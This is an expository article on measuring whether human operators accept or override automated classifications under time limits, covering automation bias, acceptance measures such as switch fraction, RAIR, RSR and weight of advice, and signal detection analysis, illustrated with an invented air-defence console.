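# Measuring How Operators Accept Automated Classifications Under Time Pressure

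## The operator, the aid and the time limit

In many jobs, an automated system now classifies a case and shows its classification to a person, who makes the final decision. The system is the aid, the person is the operator, and together they form a team. For example, software marks a suitcase as suspicious, and a screener opens it or lets it through. At a border, a program compares a traveller's face with a passport photograph, and an officer waves the traveller on or asks more questions. Employers and lawmakers usually leave the final decision to a person because they expect operators to catch the aid's mistakes. Whether operators do so has to be measured, and this is harder when they must make each decision within seconds.

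### An invented console

On a hypothetical air-defence console, radar contacts appear one at a time. The aid shows a label, "hostile" or "not hostile", beside each contact, along with the contact's speed, height and heading. The operator has ten seconds to press one of two keys. One accepts the label as the final decision, and the other replaces it with the opposite label.

Those ten seconds are the decision window, the fixed time the operator has to decide. An acceptance is any final decision that matches the aid's classification, whether the operator checked the track carefully, guessed, or pressed the same key as on the last forty contacts. A final decision that differs from the classification is an override.

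Suppose experimenters run 1,000 contacts through this console and know whether each one is hostile. A hundred are hostile, so the prevalence, the share of cases that belong to the class being looked for, is 10 percent. Any answer about a contact has one of four outcomes. The table lists these outcomes, with invented counts for the aid's labels alone.

| | Contact is hostile (100) | Contact is not hostile (900) |
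|---|---|---|
| Label "hostile" | Hit: 90 | False alarm: 90 |
| Label "not hostile" | Miss: 10 | Correct rejection: 810 |

The same four names apply to the team's final decisions, where errors have direct consequences. A miss lets an attacker keep approaching. A false alarm can kill people who pose no threat, as when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and Patriot missile batteries shot down allied aircraft in 2003.

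This aid classifies 900 of 1,000 contacts correctly, yet half of its 180 "hostile" labels are wrong because harmless contacts far outnumber hostile ones. If the prevalence of hostile contacts falls to 1 percent and the aid stays just as accurate, it labels 108 contacts "hostile", and only nine of them are. The operator then sees eleven false alarms for every hit, which matters a good deal for how they respond to the next "hostile" label.

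### Acceptance is behaviour, trust is an attitude

Much of the research on people and automation has concerned trust, but a trust score is not a measure of acceptance. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and most later work uses this definition. Researchers mostly measure trust by asking people about it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the available methods into self-report, behavioural and physiological kinds. Researchers who use behavioural methods often count acceptances and call the count trust, which confuses the attitude with the behaviour.

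Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a model from social psychology. Beliefs about the aid (for example, that it has been right all morning) shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. Time is one of those circumstances. In their example, operators trust an automated system and intend to use it but have too little time to engage it. A short time limit at the console could equally increase reliance. An operator who distrusts the aid but cannot work through the track data in ten seconds may accept its label for lack of a better option.

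Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected published correlations between trust, as measured by questionnaire, and whether people switched the automation on or agreed with it. The weighted average was .15, so differences in trust accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in behaviour. Individual correlations ranged from −.23 to .71, but the .71 came from a 1996 experiment with six participants. In a 2020 study of 360 people, the correlation was .30 with a lower degree of automation and .09 with a higher one. Trust was somewhat more closely related to where people looked. In the eye-movement studies the correlation was −.31, so more trusting participants tended to check on the automation less.

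Because these correlations compare different people, they show that a questionnaire is a poor way to identify which operators will accept the most classifications, but not how much one operator's acceptance changes when their trust changes. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability, and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use. A design team that improved an aid and then surveyed its operators' trust would probably overestimate how much their behavior had changed.

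*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a fact-checking experiment in which participants who trusted the AI system more also followed its advice more, with a correlation of .425 across the whole sample. Within each of the three explanation conditions, however, the correlation was negative (−.35 in two of them and −.17, which was indistinguishable from chance, in the third). The pooled correlation can be positive if the groups with higher average trust also have higher average agreement, even when the more trusting people within each group agree less. The pooled figure may therefore mislead anyone who uses a trust survey to predict acceptance.

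An operator's choice to accept or reject a classification also doesn't, alone, show what the operator thinks of the system. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out that two people can make the same choice while one thinks highly of the system and the other does not. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), for example, described AI systems as shallow and prone to making things up, but relied on them heavily.

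Self-assessment is also a poor check on whether people find errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a silent defect. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and some misread visible evidence of it. Trust questionnaires can still help explain why operators behave as they do, but a report on acceptance has to rest on recorded decisions.

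### Automation bias and disuse

Operators show automation bias when they accept an aid's output instead of checking it, to a degree that the aid's accuracy does not justify. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka brought the term into use in the 1990s, in research on aircraft cockpits. In *Automation*, a final report to NASA on that research, Skitka divides the resulting errors into two types. An omission error happens when people miss a problem because the aid failed to detect it. A commission error happens when they follow the aid's directive without checking it, or despite contradictory information. At the console, an operator who let "not hostile" stand on an attacker would make an omission error, and one who let "hostile" stand on an airliner would make a commission error. Both are accepted errors, meaning wrong classifications by the aid that the operator lets stand.

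One of Skitka's experiments from the late 1990s shows what a test of the bias requires. Eighty undergraduates kept a moving target centred with a joystick while they watched a map and a set of gauges for events that required a button press. A gauge that went into its red zone returned to normal after ten seconds, so slow participants missed the chance to respond. Half the participants also had an aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the other instruments were always right.

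Across 100 events, the aid failed six times to alert participants when it should have. Participants with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six events, compared with 0.18 for participants without it. The aid also gave six directives that conflicted with the instruments. Participants followed an average of 3.92 of them; nearly a quarter followed all six, and one followed none.

These results are persuasive because all the participants had a perfect source of information on the same screen and knew it was perfect, so they had no good reason to trust the aid over it. They also estimated the aid's accuracy at about 81 or 82 percent when it was 94 percent, so overrating the aid does not explain why they followed it when it was wrong. The group with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68 for the group without it, because the aid prevented more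 errors than it caused. The participants were students with ten minutes of full practice, so the sizes of these effects should not be carried over to a trained crew.

Disuse, the opposite failure, is giving an aid's output less weight than its accuracy justifies. Studies of advice often call it algorithm aversion. The term "disuse" comes from a 1997 review by Parasuraman and Riley, who also used "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "abuse" for automating a function without regard for how that affects the people who work with it. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, and the false alarms to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is. The console at 1 percent prevalence is an example. With eleven false alarms for every hit, an operator may start to override "hostile" labels by reflex and eventually override a correct one.

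Both failures occur outside the laboratory. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty relied on a faulty navigation system and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the controllers' benefit.

Because the definition of automation bias includes the phrase "to a degree that its accuracy does not justify", an operator can accept all of an aid's errors without being biased. Suppose that the track data at the console are so limited that no human could classify more accurately than the aid in ten seconds. The best policy is then to accept every label, even though this lets all 100 of the aid's errors through. To show bias, an experimenter must show that the operator had the means to know better, as Skitka's participants plainly did.

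### Who needs the measurement

Designers need to measure acceptance because their choices, such as where to set the alarm threshold or how much raw data to show beside the label, change what operators do in ways that the aid's accuracy figures don't measure. Test agencies need to measure it because they approve weapons, scanners and diagnostic systems for use by people, so the performance that matters is that of the operator and the aid together. Military laboratories were studying the problem by 2001, when Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues wrote *A Framework of Automation Use* for the US Army Research Laboratory. Their report started from the finding that operators often under-use automated aids and also rely on them too much. Commanders also need to know about acceptance when they decide how many contacts one operator may handle or whether to require a second opinion before firing, but they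 usually have less data than the other groups.

Regulators have the newest reason to measure acceptance, because the European Union's AI Act names automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of a tendency to over-rely on the output, and can disregard, override or reverse that output. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may lift this rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the oversight duties for the main list of high-risk uses were postponed by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The Act does not cover purely military systems, so it would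 not apply to the invented console.

There is still no settled way to prove compliance. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two approaches. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the operator has been told about automation bias and that there is a stop button. Or researchers can watch operators at work for a set time and count how often they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. Checklists are cheap, but a system can pass one while its operators go on accepting errors. Trials take money and expertise, and their results may not transfer to other settings. Langer and colleagues expect some combination of the two. Some counting seems necessary, since the purpose of the duty is that people catch mistakes.

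### Why one acceptance figure is not enough

Acceptances are easy to count but hard to interpret, because accepting is correct whenever the aid is right, and a useful aid is right most of the time. In the earlier example of 1,000 contacts, the aid labels 900 correctly and 100 wrongly. Suppose four operators work through them.

| Operator | Right labels accepted (of 900) | Wrong labels accepted (of 100) | Acceptance | Final decisions correct |
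|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 0 | 90% | 100% |
| B | 810 | 90 | 90% | 82% |
| C | 800 | 100 | 90% | 80% |
| D | 900 | 100 | 100% | 90% |

Operators A, B and C have the same acceptance rate because each overrides one label in ten. Operator A overrides all the wrong labels and no correct ones, B overrides labels regardless of whether they are right, and C overrides only correct ones. Operator D never overrides anything, which looks like the worst kind of rubber-stamping, but makes better decisions than B or C. These numbers are invented, but Patton notes that operators often bring the team's accuracy below the aid's, as B and C do, by rejecting good recommendations.

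An acceptance rate can be interpreted only if it is split by whether the aid was right. The rate for correct labels shows how much of the aid's value the operator keeps, and the rate for incorrect labels shows how many of its errors get through. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight itself as a task of detecting faulty outputs.

Researchers have been slow to measure separately whether people accept AI advice when they should and whether they reject it when they should. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched the literature from 2018 on for experiments that measured both, and kept 22 of 729 search results. They excluded several papers that recorded only accuracy, agreement with the AI or changes of mind. In 20 of the 22 papers the participants were novices, so the findings are weak evidence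 about a radar crew.

The split also determines the order of the work. The experimenter first chooses a measure that keeps right and wrong labels apart, and then a method of analysis that estimates an operator's ability to tell hostile from harmless separately from their readiness to answer "hostile". The experimenter then sets the length of the decision window, plants aid errors among the correct labels, enough of them to count, and compares the results with those of earlier trials. Override rates from real operations come last, because nobody has planted the errors there and the truth about a contact may not be known until months later, if ever.

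## Choosing a measure of acceptance

In each trial, an experimenter can record up to four things: the true class of the case, the aid's label, the operator's judgment before seeing the label, and the operator's final decision. The common measures of acceptance are all fractions calculated from some of these records. They differ in which events they count and which trials they include in the denominator. Changing the denominator can reverse whether acceptance appears to rise or fall.

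Researchers have not settled on one measure. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 reported a rate of "over-reliance", eight reported how often people agreed with the AI system, and eight reported how often people changed their answer to match it. Some of these names refer to more than one formula, so a reader has to check which denominator each paper uses.

### Measures that need only the final decision

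Three measures require no record of what the operator thought before the label appeared.

- Final agreement rate = final decisions that match the aid's classification ÷ all trials
- Accepted errors per aid error = wrong classifications that the operator lets stand ÷ all wrong classifications by the aid
- Correct classifications rejected = right classifications that the operator overrides ÷ all right classifications by the aid

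The final agreement rate is the plain acceptance rate. It includes every case in which the operator would have given the same answer without the aid. The other two measures split the trials by whether the aid was right. They have different denominators, so they need not add up to a fixed total.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, instead divide the count of each outcome by the total number of trials. This gives four shares that add up to 100 percent: right classifications accepted, wrong ones accepted, right ones overridden and wrong ones overridden. The team's accuracy is the share of right classifications accepted plus the share of wrong ones overridden. The aid's own accuracy is the share of right classifications accepted plus the share of right ones overridden. The team is therefore more accurate than the aid only if the operator overrides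 more wrong classifications than right ones.

These shares are useful for record-keeping but make it hard to compare aids. If operators accept wrong labels on 6 percent of all trials, they have accepted every error of an aid that is 94 percent accurate, but only 60 percent of the errors of an aid that is 90 percent accurate.

### Measures that need a first judgment

To find out whether the aid changed an operator's mind, the experimenter needs to know what the operator thought beforehand. Two measures count switches from the operator's first judgment to the aid's classification.

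- Switches per trial = switches ÷ all trials
- Switches per initial disagreement = switches ÷ trials on which the first judgment differed from the aid's classification

An operator can switch to the aid's answer only when the two disagree. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore define reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer, given that the person's own answer was different. They leave it undefined when the two answers match. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also excludes matching cases, because the person may have relied on the AI or may have reached the same answer alone.

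*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls switches per initial disagreement the "switch fraction". Many later experiments use that name, but readers can't infer the denominator from the name alone. For example, Raees and Papangelis describe it in their text as a percentage of decisions, though their formula divides by initial disagreements.

Switching is better evidence of the aid's influence than agreement, although neither measures trust. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) treated the switch percentage as the stricter measure, and *Why not both?* (2023) found it to be the stronger indicator of reliance.

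The remaining two measures split the disagreements by whether the operator or the classifier was right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) introduced them as a pair in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to a right classification ÷ trials on which the first judgment was wrong and the aid was right
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first judgments kept against a wrong classification ÷ trials on which the first judgment was right and the aid was wrong

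RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and an operator who always chose correctly between their own answer and the aid's would score 1 on each. When there are only two classes, as at the console, every disagreement counts in the denominator of exactly one measure. RAIR is then the switch rate when the aid is right, and RSR is one minus the switch rate when the aid is wrong. With three or more classes, the operator and the aid can disagree and both be wrong, and neither measure covers those trials.

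### One operator, two decision windows

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. An operator works through 400 trials with ten seconds to decide on each, and another 400 with three seconds. The aid is right on 360 trials in each set. Without the aid, the operator would be right on 320 of the ten-second trials and 260 of the three-second trials. The operator's mistakes are independent of the aid's, so with ten seconds the unaided operator would be right on 80 percent of the trials the aid gets right and 80 percent of those it gets wrong.

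| First judgment and aid | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 288 | 234 |
| Aid right, operator wrong | 72 | 126 |
| Aid wrong, operator right | 32 | 26 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 14 |

The two middle rows show the disagreements, which total 104 in the ten-second window and 152 in the three-second window. Suppose the operator switches to the aid's label in exactly half of them in both windows, whether the aid is right or wrong, and never abandons an answer that the aid shares. The operator then makes 36 switches to right labels and 16 to wrong ones in the ten-second window, and 63 and 13 in the three-second window.

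| Measure | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Final agreement rate | 348/400 = 87% | 324/400 = 81% |
| Switches per trial | 52/400 = 13% | 76/400 = 19% |
| Accepted errors per aid error | 24/40 = 60% | 27/40 = 67.5% |
| Correct classifications rejected | 36/360 = 10% | 63/360 = 17.5% |
| Switches per initial disagreement | 52/104 = 50% | 76/152 = 50% |
| RAIR | 36/72 = 50% | 63/126 = 50% |
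| RSR | 16/32 = 50% | 13/26 = 50% |
| Final decisions correct | 340/400 = 85% | 310/400 = 77.5% |

Time pressure reduced the operator's own accuracy but did not change the tendency to yield to the aid. With less time, the operator disagreed with the aid more often and so had more occasions both to switch and to hold out. An analyst who looked at switches per trial and accepted errors would therefore wrongly conclude that time pressure made the operator defer more, while one who looked at final agreement and correct classifications rejected would wrongly conclude that it made the operator defer less.

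Another reason accepted errors rise is that the operator makes the same mistake as the aid more often in the shorter window, 14 times instead of eight. But the operator switches to fewer wrong labels, 13 instead of 16. The 67.5 percent figure is still correct, and it matters to a commander because three more wrong labels get through, but it isn't evidence that haste makes people more deferential.

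Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran into a version of this problem in an experiment where real participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend. People who saw predictions from five AI models agreed with the majority in 85 percent of their final answers, while people who saw a single model agreed with it in 80 percent. This difference was statistically significant, but no other measure of reliance rose significantly, so Tsuchiya and Baba did not interpret it as greater reliance. They were right to be cautious, because agreement also rises when a panel's majority happens to match more people's first answers. But the switch fraction did rise, from 0.33 to 0.40, and with fewer than 30 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase.

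### The same count over different denominators

The "over-reliance" rate in the example depends on what the 16 and 13 switches to wrong labels are divided by. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides them by all initial disagreements, so the rate would fall from 15.4 to 8.6 percent as the window shortens. If they are divided by the aid's errors, the rate falls from 40 to 32.5 percent. If they are divided by the disagreements in which the aid was wrong, the rate is 50 percent for both windows.

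*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports an automation bias rate of about 7 percent among pathologists, using all aided trials as the denominator. By that formula, the rate for the operator in the example would fall from 4 percent to 3.25 percent. If the aid is usually right, this rate is almost bound to be low, because most trials offer no wrong advice to follow. It is not comparable with a rate per aid error from another experiment.

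The safest rule is to report switches per initial disagreement, split by whether the aid was right, and to print the counts beside the percentages. The split is necessary because the mixture of disagreements also changes with the window. The aid is right in 69 percent of disagreements in the ten-second window and 83 percent in the three-second window. If the operator yielded to five in six right labels and half of the wrong ones in both windows, the combined switch rate would still rise from 73 percent at ten seconds to 78 percent at three. The counts matter because the denominators shrink quickly. Of 400 trials at three seconds, only 26 can be used to measure whether the operator holds out against a wrong label.

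### Reading RAIR and RSR together

A high score on only one of the two measures can be misleading. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's prediction. In the group that saw no explanations, RSR was 71.9 percent and RAIR was 29.6 percent. This means that participants switched to the AI's answer 28.1 percent of the time when it was wrong and 29.6 percent of the time when it was right. They mostly kept their first answer in both cases, which suggests that they could not recognise wrong advice, although Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that they could.

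A second group also saw which words had influenced the AI. They yielded to correct advice 38.9 percent of the time and to wrong advice 30.5 percent of the time, so the gap grew from about 1.5 percentage points to about eight. This group looks modestly better at telling good advice from bad, although the increase in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

Other explanations seem to make people yield to the AI more often overall. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced a higher RAIR than those that only highlighted features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. The estimates were imprecise (the increase in RAIR could be anything from 0.3 to 32.9 percent), but both differences are in the direction one would expect if examples make an AI more persuasive regardless of whether it is right. An experimenter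 who reported only RAIR would have missed the lower RSR and concluded that the examples helped.

A combined score has the same weakness. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of trials on which people relied on the AI appropriately by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The combined gain is not evidence that explanations helped participants catch errors.

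There is also no single correct level of yielding, since an operator who cannot spot the aid's errors may do best to accept every label. In the ten-second window of the invented example, always yielding would give 360 correct decisions instead of 340. Judged by the number of correct decisions, the operator in that window relies on the aid too little, even though they accept 60 percent of its errors.

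Guo and colleagues object to the usual practice of counting every accepted error as over-reliance, because it produces this kind of contradiction. They distinguish the loss caused by accepting advice too often or too seldom overall from the loss caused by accepting it in the wrong cases. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to make a similar distinction, with one parameter for willingness to take advice and another for the ability to tell right advice from wrong.

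### Which designs permit which measures

Switches, RAIR and RSR all require a judgment-first design, in which the operator answers alone, sees the aid's classification and then answers again. In an advice-first design, the operator sees the classification with the case and answers once. Researchers can then measure final agreement, accepted errors and rejected correct classifications, but not whether the operator changed their mind. Logs from real operations usually lack this information too.

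Most of the research uses judgment-first designs. Raees and Papangelis found them in 20 of their 22 experiments, and advice-first designs in only four (some experiments used both). Schoeffer and colleagues caution that in many real jobs nobody decides independently before seeing the system's decision, and that people who have committed to an answer may stick to it. A judgment-first trial could therefore underestimate how often operators follow a label shown from the start. Giving a first answer also takes up part of a short decision window.

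An experimenter can collect the unaided and aided answers in separate sessions to keep the first answer from becoming a commitment. Rosbach and colleagues had pathologists assess the same images alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. But people don't always give the same answer twice, so some apparent switches will be ordinary inconsistency. The experimenter can estimate how many by having operators judge some cases twice without the aid.

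Another option is to keep the advice-first screen and add a block of trials without the aid, using the same decision window and equally difficult cases. Let e be the operator's unaided error rate on cases of the kind that the aid gets wrong. With two classes, the operator accepts a wrong label either by making the same mistake independently or by seeing the right answer and yielding. The switch rate for wrong labels is then

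(accepted errors per aid error − e) ÷ (1 − e).

In the example, this gives (0.60 − 0.20) ÷ 0.80 for ten seconds and (0.675 − 0.35) ÷ 0.65 for three seconds, both equal to 0.50. The same formula works for right labels if the share of right labels accepted replaces the share of errors accepted, and the operator's unaided accuracy on cases the aid gets right replaces e. For ten seconds this gives (0.90 − 0.80) ÷ 0.20, again 0.50. The estimate assumes that operators look at the evidence as carefully with the aid as without it, and that they never override a label they would have chosen themselves. If the aid makes them stop looking, the formula counts that as yielding. This is acceptable for many purposes, but the estimate can't be used to identify the trials on which operators yielded.

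### Weight of advice

Some aids show a number instead of a class. Suppose the console displays the probability that a contact is hostile. The operator first estimates 40 percent, the aid shows 60 percent and the operator settles on 50 percent. The usual measure for such cases is the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues trace to a 1997 article by Harvey and Fischer:

weight of advice = (F − I) ÷ (A − I),

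where I is the initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. Here it is (50 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.5, because the operator moved half of the way to the aid's number. A value of 0 means that the operator ignored the advice and 1 means that the operator adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved about 30 percent of the way towards advice, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI's help in which the average was about 0.54.

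Weight of advice is closely related to the switch rate. If the two classes are coded as 0 and 1, each initial disagreement gives a weight of 1 when the operator switches and 0 otherwise, so the average weight is the number of switches per initial disagreement. When the operator and the aid agree from the start, there is nothing to switch, and the formula divides by zero because A equals I.

The weight is also unreliable when the operator's initial estimate is close to the aid's. If the operator starts at 59 percent, the aid shows 60 percent and the operator ends at 62 percent, the weight is 3. A few such trials can dominate an average.

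Values outside the range from 0 to 1 can also be genuine. If an operator first estimates 40 percent and the advice is 60 percent, a final estimate of 30 percent moves away from the advice and scores −0.5, while one of 70 percent overshoots it and scores 1.5. Researchers often clip these values to 0 and 1, but Rosbach and colleagues warn that clipping can distort the average and hide the size of the effect. Clipping also gives an operator who moved away from the advice the same score of 0 as one who ignored it.

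Rosbach and colleagues also used a version built from absolute differences, |F − I| ÷ (|F − A| + |F − I|), which stays between 0 and 1 because it ignores the direction of the change. In the example, final estimates of 30 and 45 percent both score 0.25, though only the second is a move towards the aid. If the operator and the aid start with the same number and the operator then moves to any other, the score is always an uninformative 0.5.

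A regression that predicts the final estimate from the initial estimate and the advice avoids the division, so trials with A equal to I can stay in the data. The coefficient on the advice shows how much weight operators gave it on average. When the operator and the aid work from the same evidence, their estimates rise and fall together, which makes their separate contributions hard to estimate. On balance, regression is still the better main analysis. Unclipped weights and the number of trials on which A equalled I are worth reporting alongside it.

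When the operator's estimate leads to a yes-or-no action, the experimenter should also convert the estimates into classes and count how often the class changes, because none of these figures measures whether a shift in the estimate changed the action. If the rule is to fire at 80 percent, a shift from 78 to 81 percent crosses the threshold, while a larger shift from 40 to 50 percent does not.

### Matching the measure to the question

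All these measures assume that the aid gives one answer for each case. They fit less well when a person and an AI system exchange work over a long task. In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 software developers either one hour or four hours to build an application with AI tools. They estimated how many steps each developer would have needed without the tools, then calculated the share of those steps that the tools had saved. This share averaged 45 percent with the one-hour limit and 31 percent with the four-hour limit, a significant difference. Developers also kept more of the AI-written code with the shorter limit, 15 percent against 5 percent, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.072). With 20 developers in each group, this simpler measure may have missed significance only because it was noisier. A similar estimate of steps saved could suit an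 aid that gathers the track data and ranks the contacts as well as labelling them.

For single classifications and estimates, the choice depends on what the experimenter needs to know and whether the design records a first judgment.

| Question | Measure | First judgment needed? |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the final decision match the aid's classification? | Final agreement rate | No |
| How many of the aid's errors get through? | Accepted errors per aid error | No |
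| How much of the aid's correct output is lost? | Correct classifications rejected | No |
| Does the operator improve on the aid? | Wrong classifications overridden minus right ones overridden, per trial | No |
| How many final decisions does the aid change? | Switches per trial | Yes |
| How readily does the operator yield? | Switches per initial disagreement | Yes |
| Does the operator yield in the right cases? | RAIR and RSR, read together | Yes |
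| How far does a numerical estimate move towards the aid's? | Weight of advice, or a regression | Yes |

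## Analysing decisions with signal detection theory

An operator who accepts almost every "hostile" label, including the wrong ones, may be unable to tell hostile contacts from harmless ones in the time allowed, or may be able to but answer "hostile" on slight evidence for fear of missing an attacker. Acceptance and switch rates can't separate these explanations, but signal detection theory can, because it estimates the operator's ability and their readiness to answer "hostile" as two separate numbers. With those numbers, an experimenter can also calculate how often an ideal operator would accept the aid's labels and compare that with the recorded acceptance rate.

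### Sensitivity and cutoff

The theory assumes that an operator who looks at a contact gets some amount of evidence that it is hostile. Hostile contacts produce more evidence on average, but the amount varies within each class, so some harmless contacts produce more than some hostile ones. The operator answers "hostile" whenever the evidence exceeds a cutoff. In the standard version, the evidence from each class is normally distributed, with the same standard deviation for both.

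Two rates are then enough to estimate everything. The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile contacts that the operator calls hostile, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless contacts that the operator calls hostile. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. The formulas are

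d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions. A value of 0 means the operator is guessing. The cutoff, c, is measured from the midpoint between the two averages. A negative c means the operator needs little evidence to answer "hostile", and a positive c means they need a lot.

For example, one operator working without an aid might have a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 31 percent, while another has rates of 69 and 16 percent. Both have a d′ of 1.49, so they are equally good at telling the classes apart. Their cutoffs are −0.25 and +0.25, so the first operator gets more hits only by answering "hostile" more readily.

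The formulas break down when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy is to add half a trial to each cell of the table, which gives

corrected rate = (number of "hostile" answers + 0.5) ÷ (number of contacts + 1).

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for instance, uses this correction to measure how well people can tell AI teammates from human ones. It is best to apply the correction to every operator and condition, including those without perfect rates. However, the corrected z depends on the number of trials. An operator who detects 20 of 20 hostile contacts gets a z of 1.98, while one who detects 200 of 200 gets 2.81. Values of d′ from blocks of very different lengths are therefore not comparable when performance is near perfect.

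### A separate cutoff for each label

To measure the aid's influence, the experimenter splits the trials by the aid's label and calculates d′ and c for each set. Here are invented results for one operator who saw 200 hostile and 200 harmless contacts, with an aid that labelled 90 percent of each class correctly.

| Aid's label | True class | Contacts | Operator answered "hostile" |
|---|---|---|---|
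| "Hostile" | Hostile | 180 | 161 |
| "Hostile" | Harmless | 20 | 8 |
| "Not hostile" | Hostile | 20 | 12 |
| "Not hostile" | Harmless | 180 | 19 |

After a "hostile" label, the corrected hit rate is 161.5/181 and the corrected false-alarm rate is 8.5/21, which gives a d′ of 1.48 and a c of −0.50. After a "not hostile" label, the rates are 12.5/21 and 19.5/181, which gives the same d′ but a c of +0.50. The operator needed much less evidence to call a contact hostile when the aid had labelled it hostile. The difference between the two values of c, here 1.0, measures how strongly the label influenced the operator's decisions.

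An analyst who did not split the trials would miss this, because c over all 400 contacts is 0, as if the operator had no leaning. The team's d′ is 2.19, which is above the operator's 1.48 but below the 2.54 that the aid's labels alone would give, so adding this operator to the aid made the decisions worse.

The distance between the cutoffs has two parts, which an experimenter can separate by running a block of trials without the aid:

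compliance = unaided cutoff − cutoff after "hostile"

reliance = cutoff after "not hostile" − unaided cutoff

Compliance is acting when the aid raises an alarm, and reliance is holding back when it stays silent. If this operator's unaided cutoff was 0.2, compliance is 0.7 and reliance is 0.3, so the operator responds strongly to alarms but less strongly to their absence. If the unaided cutoff was −0.5, compliance would be zero for the same data.

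Meyer (2001), in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, suggested that compliance and reliance might be two separate dimensions of trust. In the experiment, students did a detection task modelled on the control of a production process, with a warning indicator whose validity varied between conditions. They adjusted only partly to its validity and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end of the experiment. Such warnings were especially hard to ignore when the display combined them with the readings that the students were judging. Compliance and reliance are worth reporting separately because they may be distinct dimensions of trust, and because an aid's false alarms and misses may affect them differently.

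A good aid makes few errors, so a few responses can noticeably change estimates from the split data. If the operator in the table had accepted ten of the 20 false "hostile" labels instead of eight, d′ after "hostile" would have been 1.24 instead of 1.48, and c would have been −0.62.

Some researchers report a single cutoff, which is harder to interpret. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, either without help or with an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. However, the three groups that received recommendations had cutoffs between 0.19 and 0.34 lower than the group without AI. A further group could explore the AI's evidence but saw no recommendation, and its cutoff did not differ significantly from that of the group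 without AI. Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations lower people's standard of evidence without affecting their accuracy.

That may be right, but the study reported one cutoff per group instead of a separate cutoff after each kind of recommendation. A lower overall cutoff could also mean that participants followed recommendations that included many "yes" answers. Each participant judged only ten puzzles in training and ten in the test, so the individual estimates must have been very rough.

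### How often the best operator accepts

The usual model of aided decisions is the contingent criterion model, which Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985. In this model the operator reads the aid's label, moves the criterion (the cutoff) accordingly and then judges the contact. The label changes the cutoff but not d′. The model also assumes that, within each class, the aid's errors are unrelated to the operator's.

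The best cutoff depends on how much the label reveals. Let p be the probability that a contact is hostile, given its label. If the operator's evidence, measured from the midpoint, is x, then the natural logarithm of the odds that the contact is hostile is x × d′ + ln[p/(1 − p)]. When both kinds of error are equally costly, the operator should answer "hostile" if this sum is above zero. The best cutoff is therefore

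c* = ln[(1 − p)/p] ÷ d′.

*Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a later experiment, gives the resulting hit rate after each label as Φ(d′/2 − c\*) and the false-alarm rate as Φ(−d′/2 − c\*), where Φ is the inverse of z.

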